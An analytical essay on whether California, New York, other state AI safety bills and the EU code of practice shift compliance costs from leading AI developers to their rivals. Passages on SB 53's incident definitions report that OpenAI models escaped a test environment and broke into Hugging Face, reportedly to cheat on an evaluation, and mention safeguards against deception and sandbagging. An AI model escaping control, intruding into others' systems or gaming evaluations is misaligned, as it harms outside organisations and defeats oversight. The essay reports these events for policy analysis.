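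Publicity may influence companies more than fines do. Customers, investors and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a company may not want its own to look short and vague next to the others. Brookings expects buyers and investors to start treating such documents as normal, which could push companies with weaker frameworks to do more than the law requires. That would cost them money, but the pressure would come from people who had read the frameworks and wanted better ones.

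SB 53 could also raise costs later for companies with weaker safety practices, by making stricter laws easier to pass. Legislators can learn from companies' disclosures which practices are affordable, then require them of everyone. A company with stronger practices that expected this might support a cheap law now, hoping for a costlier one later. Anthropic said publicly that it wanted SB 53 to lead to further regulation, but a company that simply thought the law was too weak would have said the same.

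### How the bill shrank

SB 53 was stricter until early September 2025. The Assembly committee listed the changes made to meet opponents' objections, which included:

- dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030
- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million
- limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm
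- replacing public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries
- removing the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Amodei gave his own account in December 2026, in a post on X replying to a critic who also wanted strong rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated the post in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had prepared an earlier, stronger draft that fed into the bill, and that the bill's author then had to compromise until at least one large AI company besides Anthropic could be at least neutral.

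Amodei did not name the company, but OpenAI is a plausible candidate. A Politico headline that KQED linked to at the time mentioned apparent input from OpenAI and others. Fortune has since reported that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, while Brookings found that OpenAI and Google had not opposed the law. These reports would fit a company that fought the bill until it was amended and then let it pass.

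If Amodei is right, SB 53 is a poor example of a company imposing costs on its rivals, because at least one large rival was influential enough to get the bill cut back to a version it could accept. The higher revenue threshold also spared companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which could be hurt most easily by fixed compliance costs. The law that passed was less useful for burdening competitors than the bill had been a week earlier.

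Amodei had reason to present Anthropic's record favourably, and his post does not explain what was in the stronger draft. But there is some evidence from the time. When Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments, it also asked for developers to disclose their tests and safeguards in greater detail than the bill required, and for regulators to be able to update the rules. The amendments had just removed the Attorney General's power to make some of those updates.

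But Anthropic did not ask California to set the level of testing. Its endorsement welcomed disclosure as an alternative to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, Wiener's vetoed 2024 bill. Amodei told KQED that precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. A company that mainly wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have had a strong reason to ask for a required level of testing close to its own. Anthropic argued against that approach in 2025, which is better evidence about its motives than anything in the 2026 post.

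### The GPT-5.3-Codex accusation

In early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The rating meant OpenAI thought the model might be capable enough to help cause significant cyber harm, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale.

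*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards required by its own safety framework. The framework required these safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Under SB 53, breaking such a promise could now be illegal.

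OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

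Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also questioned whether OpenAI could know that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

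OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, since safeguards against a model acting on its own matter most when it can act for a long time. The timing is harder to defend, because SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the unclear passage before the model's release and explain why, with little effort. Instead, the company chose the reading that favoured it in a report released with the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

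Nobody has publicly resolved the dispute. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Reporting on SB 53 through early December 2026 mentions no fine or lawsuit, in this case or any other.

Whatever the answer, this first public accusation was against a company with a detailed framework and an established testing programme. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had defined a "high" category, said publicly that the model belonged in it and specified the safeguards that should follow. The group could not have made the same case against a company with no risk categories.

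The episode gives developers, especially those with the most specific promises, a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A regulator that wanted to preserve those promises could treat vagueness as a failure to describe the required subjects.

### Why the law missed the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the law, and that OpenAI disclosed its own incident voluntarily. The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

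The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Developers have to report only four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such deception.

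OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The incident fits the law's deception category most closely. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The state would still have had to find that the models deceived OpenAI and that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

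An earlier version of SB 53 might have covered the escape. Wiener's July 2025 press release gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident and did not mention injury. The September amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm. The compromise that helped the bill pass may therefore have let the most prominent AI escape of the following year go unreported to the state. Wiener told Pho that settling for a narrower law than SB 1047 had been a mistake.

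On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another organisation's security to reach confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

This request fits the cost-shift claim better than Anthropic's 2025 endorsement did. OpenAI had just adopted new monitoring that used roughly 20% more computing, and it described the new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". If California required comparable monitoring, OpenAI would already have most of it, while a rival with $1 billion of affected computing might have to spend around $200 million to add it. Rivals could not comply by writing a vaguer policy. The technology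 executive Darren Kimura told Fortune that OpenAI could absorb such costs more easily than some competitors.

The public-interest case for the request is also much stronger than usual. What happened with OpenAI's own models showed the danger of a developer not monitoring them closely enough, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, around the kind it had just had, so a legislature would need to check whether cheaper monitoring could catch them and whether the definition left out other dangers.

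### Enforcement, and what California may change

Very little is public about how developers have complied. By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents, which will contain only anonymous totals, and the Attorney General must start publishing similar summaries of whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can read the frameworks and system cards but can't tell whether the state has received many incident reports or none.

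*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues on implementing SB 53, defends the law's basic approach. It argues that because AI changes so fast, acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave society exposed. The law is meant to ease that dilemma by trusting companies to design their own practices while producing evidence that the state can check.

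They identify three early decisions that will shape how the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. The required level of detail affects cost most. If California accepts general statements, a laggard can comply for very little. If it insists on measurable thresholds and named tests, a laggard must do more work, and a leader has less reason to make its own promises vaguer.

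The Carnegie report also urges California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 does less to check companies' claims than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests. A company's framework must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the final law dropped the audit requirement that would have made it use them.

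Several of the report's contributors now work for organisations with a stake in its answers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, has joined Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its advice wrong, but they show how few people design and interpret these rules. That is a better reason to worry about industry influence than anything in the text of SB 53.

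California's government has since moved towards the verification that the law lacks. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require independent verification of the frameworks and reports of a range of incidents in which companies lose control of a model (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also told the agencies to speed up work on two new laws that set up oversight of independent verifiers and AI auditors.

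The agencies' recommendations, released in November, would end the central feature of SB 53, which is that companies write their own safety frameworks. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards that every AI company must follow. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency.

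A baseline set at the leading developers' current practice could cause a large shift in costs, which SB 53 does not. Applying that baseline to every AI company could also endanger the small firms that SB 53's revenue threshold protects.

The next governor will probably have to settle the details. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that Newsom planned an executive order to let agencies start preparing before any of the bills passed. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has called the November report a starting point and said he wants standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown powers written into law.

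## State bills that asked for more than developers already did

If making their existing practices law costs leading developers almost nothing, their support should weaken when a bill requires more than they already do. SB 53 was a poor test because it required so little. Other state bills went further, beginning with SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024.

### SB 1047

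The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It required a written safety plan and tests for dangerous abilities, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted by the end of 2023. It also included four duties that went beyond those practices.

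| Duty in the final bill | What the leaders did in 2024 | What it would have added for them |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | Ran their models on servers they could switch off | Some engineering, and a written plan for when to use it |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | Invited outside experts to test some models | A yearly check on whether the company had complied |
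| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Made similar promises and judged for themselves whether they had kept them | A court's judgment in place of the company's |
| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, or face fines tied to the cost of training | Faced only ordinary lawsuits | A large new legal risk |

The shutdown duty would have cost a closed developer little. It covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies held by others. The legal risk would have been the larger expense. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained on $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum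 under SB 53.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI was already a leader on testing and safety plans, so complying with much of the bill should have cost it little. It told Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle the risks the bill addressed.

Anthropic took a middle position, offering in July to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. It wanted the Legislature to drop a proposed state agency and stop the state from punishing companies before any harm had occurred. Companies would instead be liable after a catastrophe, and a court would consider the quality of their safety plans. The Legislature accepted much of this in August. It dropped the agency, restricted penalties before harm, and asked developers for "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" that their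 models were safe. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

These amendments fit poorly with the theory that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. An agency that could reject a weak safety plan before anything went wrong would in effect have set a minimum standard, and companies below it would have had to pay to meet it. When companies are only liable after a disaster, each chooses its own precautions and takes the risk that they fail. Anthropic asked for this second approach, which was easier on companies with weak precautions but also on Anthropic, since it would have been subject to the same agency.

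Elon Musk fits the theory even less well. In late August he wrote on X that California should probably pass the bill, although it was a tough call. His company xAI had no published safety framework and did not release a draft until February 2025, so it stood to spend more on compliance than OpenAI. Musk had warned about AI for years and may have supported the bill for that reason. But he was also suing OpenAI, and a company that is behind can gain from a law that slows the companies ahead of it, even if compliance is expensive for everyone.

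Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules applied whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting.

### Amodei's account of the negotiation

In his December 2026 post defending Anthropic's record on SB 53, Dario Amodei wrote much more about SB 1047. In 凤凰网's translation, he recalls that Anthropic soon concluded the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and Anthropic, with about 500 employees, was not yet large. It also concluded that the large companies hated the bill far more than they usually hate legislation. Amodei is fairly sure the original version never had a chance.

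Amodei then spent many hours a day for several weeks working on a compromise. He read the bill repeatedly, asked other companies what worried them and studied how similar laws had worked in other industries. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its author and drafted most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic would not concede more because the bill would no longer have been worth supporting. He says one investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

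Amodei read public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and lobbyists as self-interested, to check whether the accusation of regulatory capture was sound. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI in a way that makes basically no sense. He gives no argument for this in the post, and the omission matters because the theory of raising rivals' costs does apply to some AI laws.

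His account is plausible where other evidence can check it. The Legislature adopted much of what Anthropic proposed, and the large companies stayed opposed. But only Anthropic could say how close those companies came to neutrality, and it has an interest in portraying its amendments as necessary to pass a law, although the amended bill still failed.

The post was a reply to Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that it was time to judge the company by what it did. He was complaining that Anthropic asked for too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, had made a similar complaint in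 October about the company's leaked federal draft.

The post then drew almost 1.9 million views and a different complaint from X user Alexey Fateev, who asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law. He wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power and control over who can develop AI. 华尔街见闻 reports that others saw an attempt to suppress the open models that threaten Anthropic's business.

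Both groups can point to facts. Amodei drafted legislation, mostly in private, and most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were worried about that kind of agenda-setting. But the amendments he describes made SB 1047 milder for every developer, so they are a poor example of seizing control over who can build AI. They fit Bullock's complaint better. If a company can rewrite a bill because legislators think they need its consent, the bill may end up close to what that company can comfortably do.

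### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill required safety plans and incident reports and, like SB 1047, banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier draft had required yearly outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before the vote.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes with its sponsors that brought it close to SB 53.

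| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As agreed, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for training | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
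| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New state office to oversee developers | None | One in the Department of Financial Services |

The changes removed the one duty that would have let a court overrule a company's decision to release a model. The leading developers could meet most of the remaining duties with documents they already had. The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only when something goes wrong.

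Anthropic viewed the bill more favorably once it was made less strict. In June 2025 Jack Clark said the company had taken no position, but that the bill looked too broad and its fines could endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that he had written it to exclude such companies. When Hochul signed the milder version, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and called for a federal law.

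That is what the cost-shift claim predicts a leader would do, but a company that sincerely thought the fines were too high would do the same. As with SB 53, the higher revenue threshold makes the cost-shift explanation somewhat less likely, because it spared the rivals that were easiest to push out of the market.

### Illinois, Massachusetts and outside evaluators

Illinois enacted a third frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei calls it the strongest in the country and says Anthropic played a key role in passing it, though he doesn't specify in his post which provisions make it stronger. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative think tank AEI, groups it with the California and New York laws, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI thinks regulation should start with mandated transparency because prescriptive rules can't keep up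 with changes in AI.

If all three laws mostly make developers disclose and keep their own commitments, even the strongest may cost a leading developer little. That cost depends largely on whether a law also requires outside checks. Amodei says that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic also promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. In Massachusetts, the disagreement over outside checks became public. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a state Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Axios had described the version Anthropic endorsed as requiring tests every six months, and OpenAI had backed a version with no such requirement.

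The fees would be modest for a company that already hires evaluators. In an invented example with two developers, each assessment costs $2 million and proving compliance costs each developer $1 million. One developer already commissions two assessments a year, and the other commissions none.

| Required interval | Developer with two assessments a year | Developer with none | Cost shift |
|---|---|---|---|
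| Six months (two a year) | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| Four months (three a year) | $3 million | $7 million | $4 million |

The shorter interval costs both companies more and leaves the gap between them unchanged, as in the earlier example of a law stricter than the leader's own practice. Even $7 million a year is trivial for a company that spends billions on training.

OpenAI and Google already used outside testers, so the fee is probably not why they dislike compulsory assessments. A compulsory assessment would reduce their control over what evaluators examine and when, and a critical public report could become evidence in a lawsuit. These burdens could be large for any developer, including Anthropic.

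Anthropic is still better placed than most developers. Its policy already promises risk reports every three to six months, a range that includes the interval in the Massachusetts proposal, and lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside review of them. Of the state bills, this one comes closest to what critics describe, in which a leading developer backs a state standard close to its own practice while its main rivals object. Anthropic would lose discretion, however, because the bill would require the outside review that the Trust can now choose whether to demand.

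### What else could explain the companies' positions

The developers' support did generally fall as the bills became more demanding, but nearly every theory of corporate behaviour predicts that. Even a company indifferent to its rivals will prefer a cheap law to an expensive one. Evidence for the cost-shift claim would have to show that a leading developer supports a law because its rivals will pay more, and would lose interest if they didn't.

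OpenAI's record comes closest. It opposed SB 1047, resisted outside evaluators in Massachusetts, and asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring just after adopting expensive monitoring itself. But the July break-in at Hugging Face had also given it an obvious public reason to ask. Google's and Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to explain, because both tested their models in 2024 and would have had a head start over weaker developers under the bill.

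Legal risk better explains their opposition. Fines under SB 1047 grew with the cost of training, so the largest developers faced the largest potential fines, however careful they already were. A safety team can estimate the cost of a test, but not what a jury will consider reasonable care after an unprecedented disaster. This would also explain why the large companies, by Amodei's account, hated SB 1047 so much more than ordinary legislation, and why they found the RAISE Act easier to accept once the ban on risky releases was removed.

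Amodei explains Anthropic's positions by what was politically possible. He says that the company always sought the strongest law it thought could pass, and that in 2025 and 2026 it put most of its effort into defence, including against attempts at federal preemption. By mid-2026, he writes, both AI and the politics had moved far enough for Anthropic to go beyond transparency and support mandatory testing that could block a release. Anthropic did ask for more in 2026 than it had in 2025, which is consistent with his account. But the explanation would fit almost any position, because whenever Anthropic supports a mild bill, it can say that a stronger one would have failed, and nobody can test that claim.

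One part of his argument does not depend on politics. He expects Anthropic and safety advocates to disagree sometimes about whether a provision would work, and his example is the power to block a model's release. He argues that agencies with unlimited discretion often have no need to develop a rigorous process and may become lax about what they approve, while an agency that must justify its decisions to a court has to do careful work.

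The argument has some merit, because an agency that expects a judge to read its reasons will probably document its tests better. But going to court takes time, and a model that is already helping attackers can do a lot of damage in a month. The preference also suits a company that releases models often and can afford good lawyers. Amodei concedes that Anthropic is not free of bias and asks advocates not to dismiss its views automatically. That seems fair, but his post gives no example of an agency with wide discretion that became lax, and one or two would have made the argument much stronger.

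I would put most weight on legal risk for the companies that opposed these bills, and less on any plan to burden rivals.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. It helped weaken the part of SB 1047 that would have hurt lagging developers most, and later backed a Massachusetts bill that suited its own schedule.

### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced several bills that go well beyond what developers now do. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that another bill deals with developers' liability, which made SB 1047 so unpopular with the companies.

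Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. Her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), describes most of the changes. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill would lower the computing threshold and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
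| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside evaluators | The company describes how it uses them | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders |

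The state would choose the evaluators, so even a company that already hires its own would have to give people it did not select access to its work. An emergency order could also stop its training. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) notes that the reported text contains no estimate of what companies would pay.

AB 1's new definition of a large developer could affect competition more than the evaluators do. A laboratory with no products and $400 million of research spending is exempt from most of SB 53 but would face AB 1's strictest duties. If those duties cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), they would take 10% of the budget of a company just above the threshold and 0.1% of the budget of one spending $10 billion. SB 53's revenue threshold largely removed the danger that fixed costs would drive out small competitors, and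 AB 1 would partly bring it back. But research spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company can build a dangerous model.

AB 1 would also cover escapes like those of summer 2026, which SB 53 did not cover. As under SB 53, the reporting burden would fall most heavily on companies that look for problems. Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office sued OpenAI in November over its handling of the tests, said the company had acknowledged 79 other incidents involving lost control of models or access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A developer with poor monitoring might have found far fewer incidents and had less to report. Requiring every developer to monitor its models, as OpenAI proposed in August, would reduce that advantage.

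Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further. Large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state would cap the share of computing that developers could use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would also make developers wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name. He also said the cost of the evaluations was still undecided.

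The cap would apply only to the five companies, so a sixth lab could catch up while they slowed down. This is almost the opposite of a law that spares leaders. Mowshowitz makes this point to critics who call such bills regulatory capture, arguing that the meaningful restrictions would fall on frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and leave them worse off.

Among the five, though, a cap on shares could protect whoever is ahead. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of computing and devotes 600 to building better models, while a rival with 500 units devotes 450 to catching up. A cap of 30% would limit them to 300 and 150. The leader would go from using a third more computing than its rival to using twice as much, because the rival could no longer make up for its smaller size by devoting a larger share. A lab outside the five with 400 units could still devote 360 and overtake both.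 Who gains would depend heavily on where the state set the threshold for coverage and how often it changed it.

By 8 December no major developer had taken a public position on either bill, but some of their employees had. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supported both bills based on what he had heard, and that Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, was very excited. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought AB 1 seemed good but had doubts about SB 27's caps on shares of computing. Employees don't bear the cost of compliance as shareholders do, so their support is weak evidence of what positions the companies will take.

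Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27 at its launch, doubted that there were any real leaders to favour. According to White, he said that companies mostly neglect basic safety precautions because none will risk falling behind. He was promoting the bill, and the leading developers do more than his remark suggests, but it is fair about the protections that none of them has built.

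Anthropic has made it harder for itself than for any other developer to stay silent on the bills. In a post that appeared within a day of them and does not mention them, Amodei promises to support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, a waiting period to slow self-improvement, and delays when a model fails to meet safety conditions. AB 1 and SB 27 contain versions of most of these. He does not propose a cap on computing, and his argument that agencies should have to justify themselves in court may conflict with AB 1's emergency orders. He wrote that Anthropic would support bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills matched its ideas, and that it would soon be clear whether the company had kept its word.

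## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The American state laws passed so far mostly let developers write their own safety standards. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the main duties itself and lets a regulator decide whether a company has met them.

Article 53 of the Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. Their developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market,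 enforcement begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

The Act leaves open how to do most of this, so 13 independent experts drafted a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But under the code's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has obeyed the Act.

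### What signatories promise

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) closely follows the design of developers' scaling policies, using risk tiers as its thresholds. It also goes further than those policies, much more so on some measures than on others.

| Measure | What leading developers already did | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
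| Safety framework | Published thresholds and the protections each would trigger | Forecasts of when models will pass the next tier, a yearly review that records any breaches, and an unredacted copy for the regulator |
| Assessment before release | Tested for dangerous abilities, especially with weapons and cyberattacks | A compulsory assessment of manipulation, and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
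| Outside evaluation | Invited testers of their own choosing to examine some models | Independent evaluators for most models that are riskier than earlier ones, and free access for outsiders after release |
| Security | Protected model weights to a standard each company set for itself | Protection against a defined kind of attacker, and against insiders |
| Incident reports | Had no such duty to a European regulator | A first report within two to 15 days, and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident |

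Every signatory with a covered model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI had stopped evaluating its models specifically for persuasion three months before the code came out. By signing, it agreed to assess manipulation, which is a similar risk.

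Signatories also promise that they "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they find its risks acceptable. On paper, this promise has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made it, although their own policies make allowance for what rivals do. But each company decides what counts as acceptable, as long as it justifies its criteria and leaves a margin of safety. A developer could argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk when a rival has already released one like it, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

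The rules on outside evaluation limit a developer's control over its evaluators. An evaluator must not depend on the developer financially. After release, the developer must give a number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the model produces. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It can skip outside evaluation before release if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified.

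The code's security requirements probably cost the leaders most, because even their public records on protecting model weights had gaps. The code requires defences against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. The defences must also cover insiders, including senior researchers, industrial spies on the staff and the AI models themselves. Two months before the code appeared, Anthropic decided that its own protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It may now have to guard some models better than its scaling policy requires, although the code does not specify how skilled an insider the defences must stop.

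Under the code, a company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category seems to fit the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which California did not count as reportable under SB 53.

### Who signed, and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as having signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list.

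Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company would sign but worried that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI also signed, and in July 2026 it outlined how its safety and security work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

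xAI signed only the safety chapter. Its statement, which The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, began "xAI supports AI safety". The company considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and must show that it complies with those parts of the Act in some other way.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

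These choices don't match the companies' earlier records on voluntary safety. xAI never signed the White House commitments and was late to publish a framework, yet it accepted the safety chapter and rejected the two chapters that have least to do with catastrophic risk. If the safety chapter were meant to burden companies that lagged on safety, xAI should have been among the first to object. Meta was in the top six on the White House commitments and had already published a framework, but it was the only large American developer to reject the whole code.

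Mistral, which had no published framework in late 2025, signed the full code. Signing may not have required it to publish much. The code requires a company to publish a summary of its framework only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so a signatory could have a framework that nobody outside the AI Office has read. A company that neither has nor plans to build a systemic-risk model can also sign the safety chapter without taking on most of its costs.

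### What it costs to stay out

A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties as one that does, but it has to work out for itself what the Act requires, then persuade the AI Office that it has done enough. Signatories were also likely to get less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bertuzzi adds that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

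Not signing the code can still be cheaper. In the invented case of a $40 million programme, signing would add $3 million to the leader's costs and $38 million to the laggard's, which now spends $5 million. If the laggard thinks a $25 million programme would satisfy the Act, and that proving this to the regulator would cost $10 million, not signing would add only $30 million to its costs (25 − 5 + 10). The cost shift would then fall from $35 million to $27 million.

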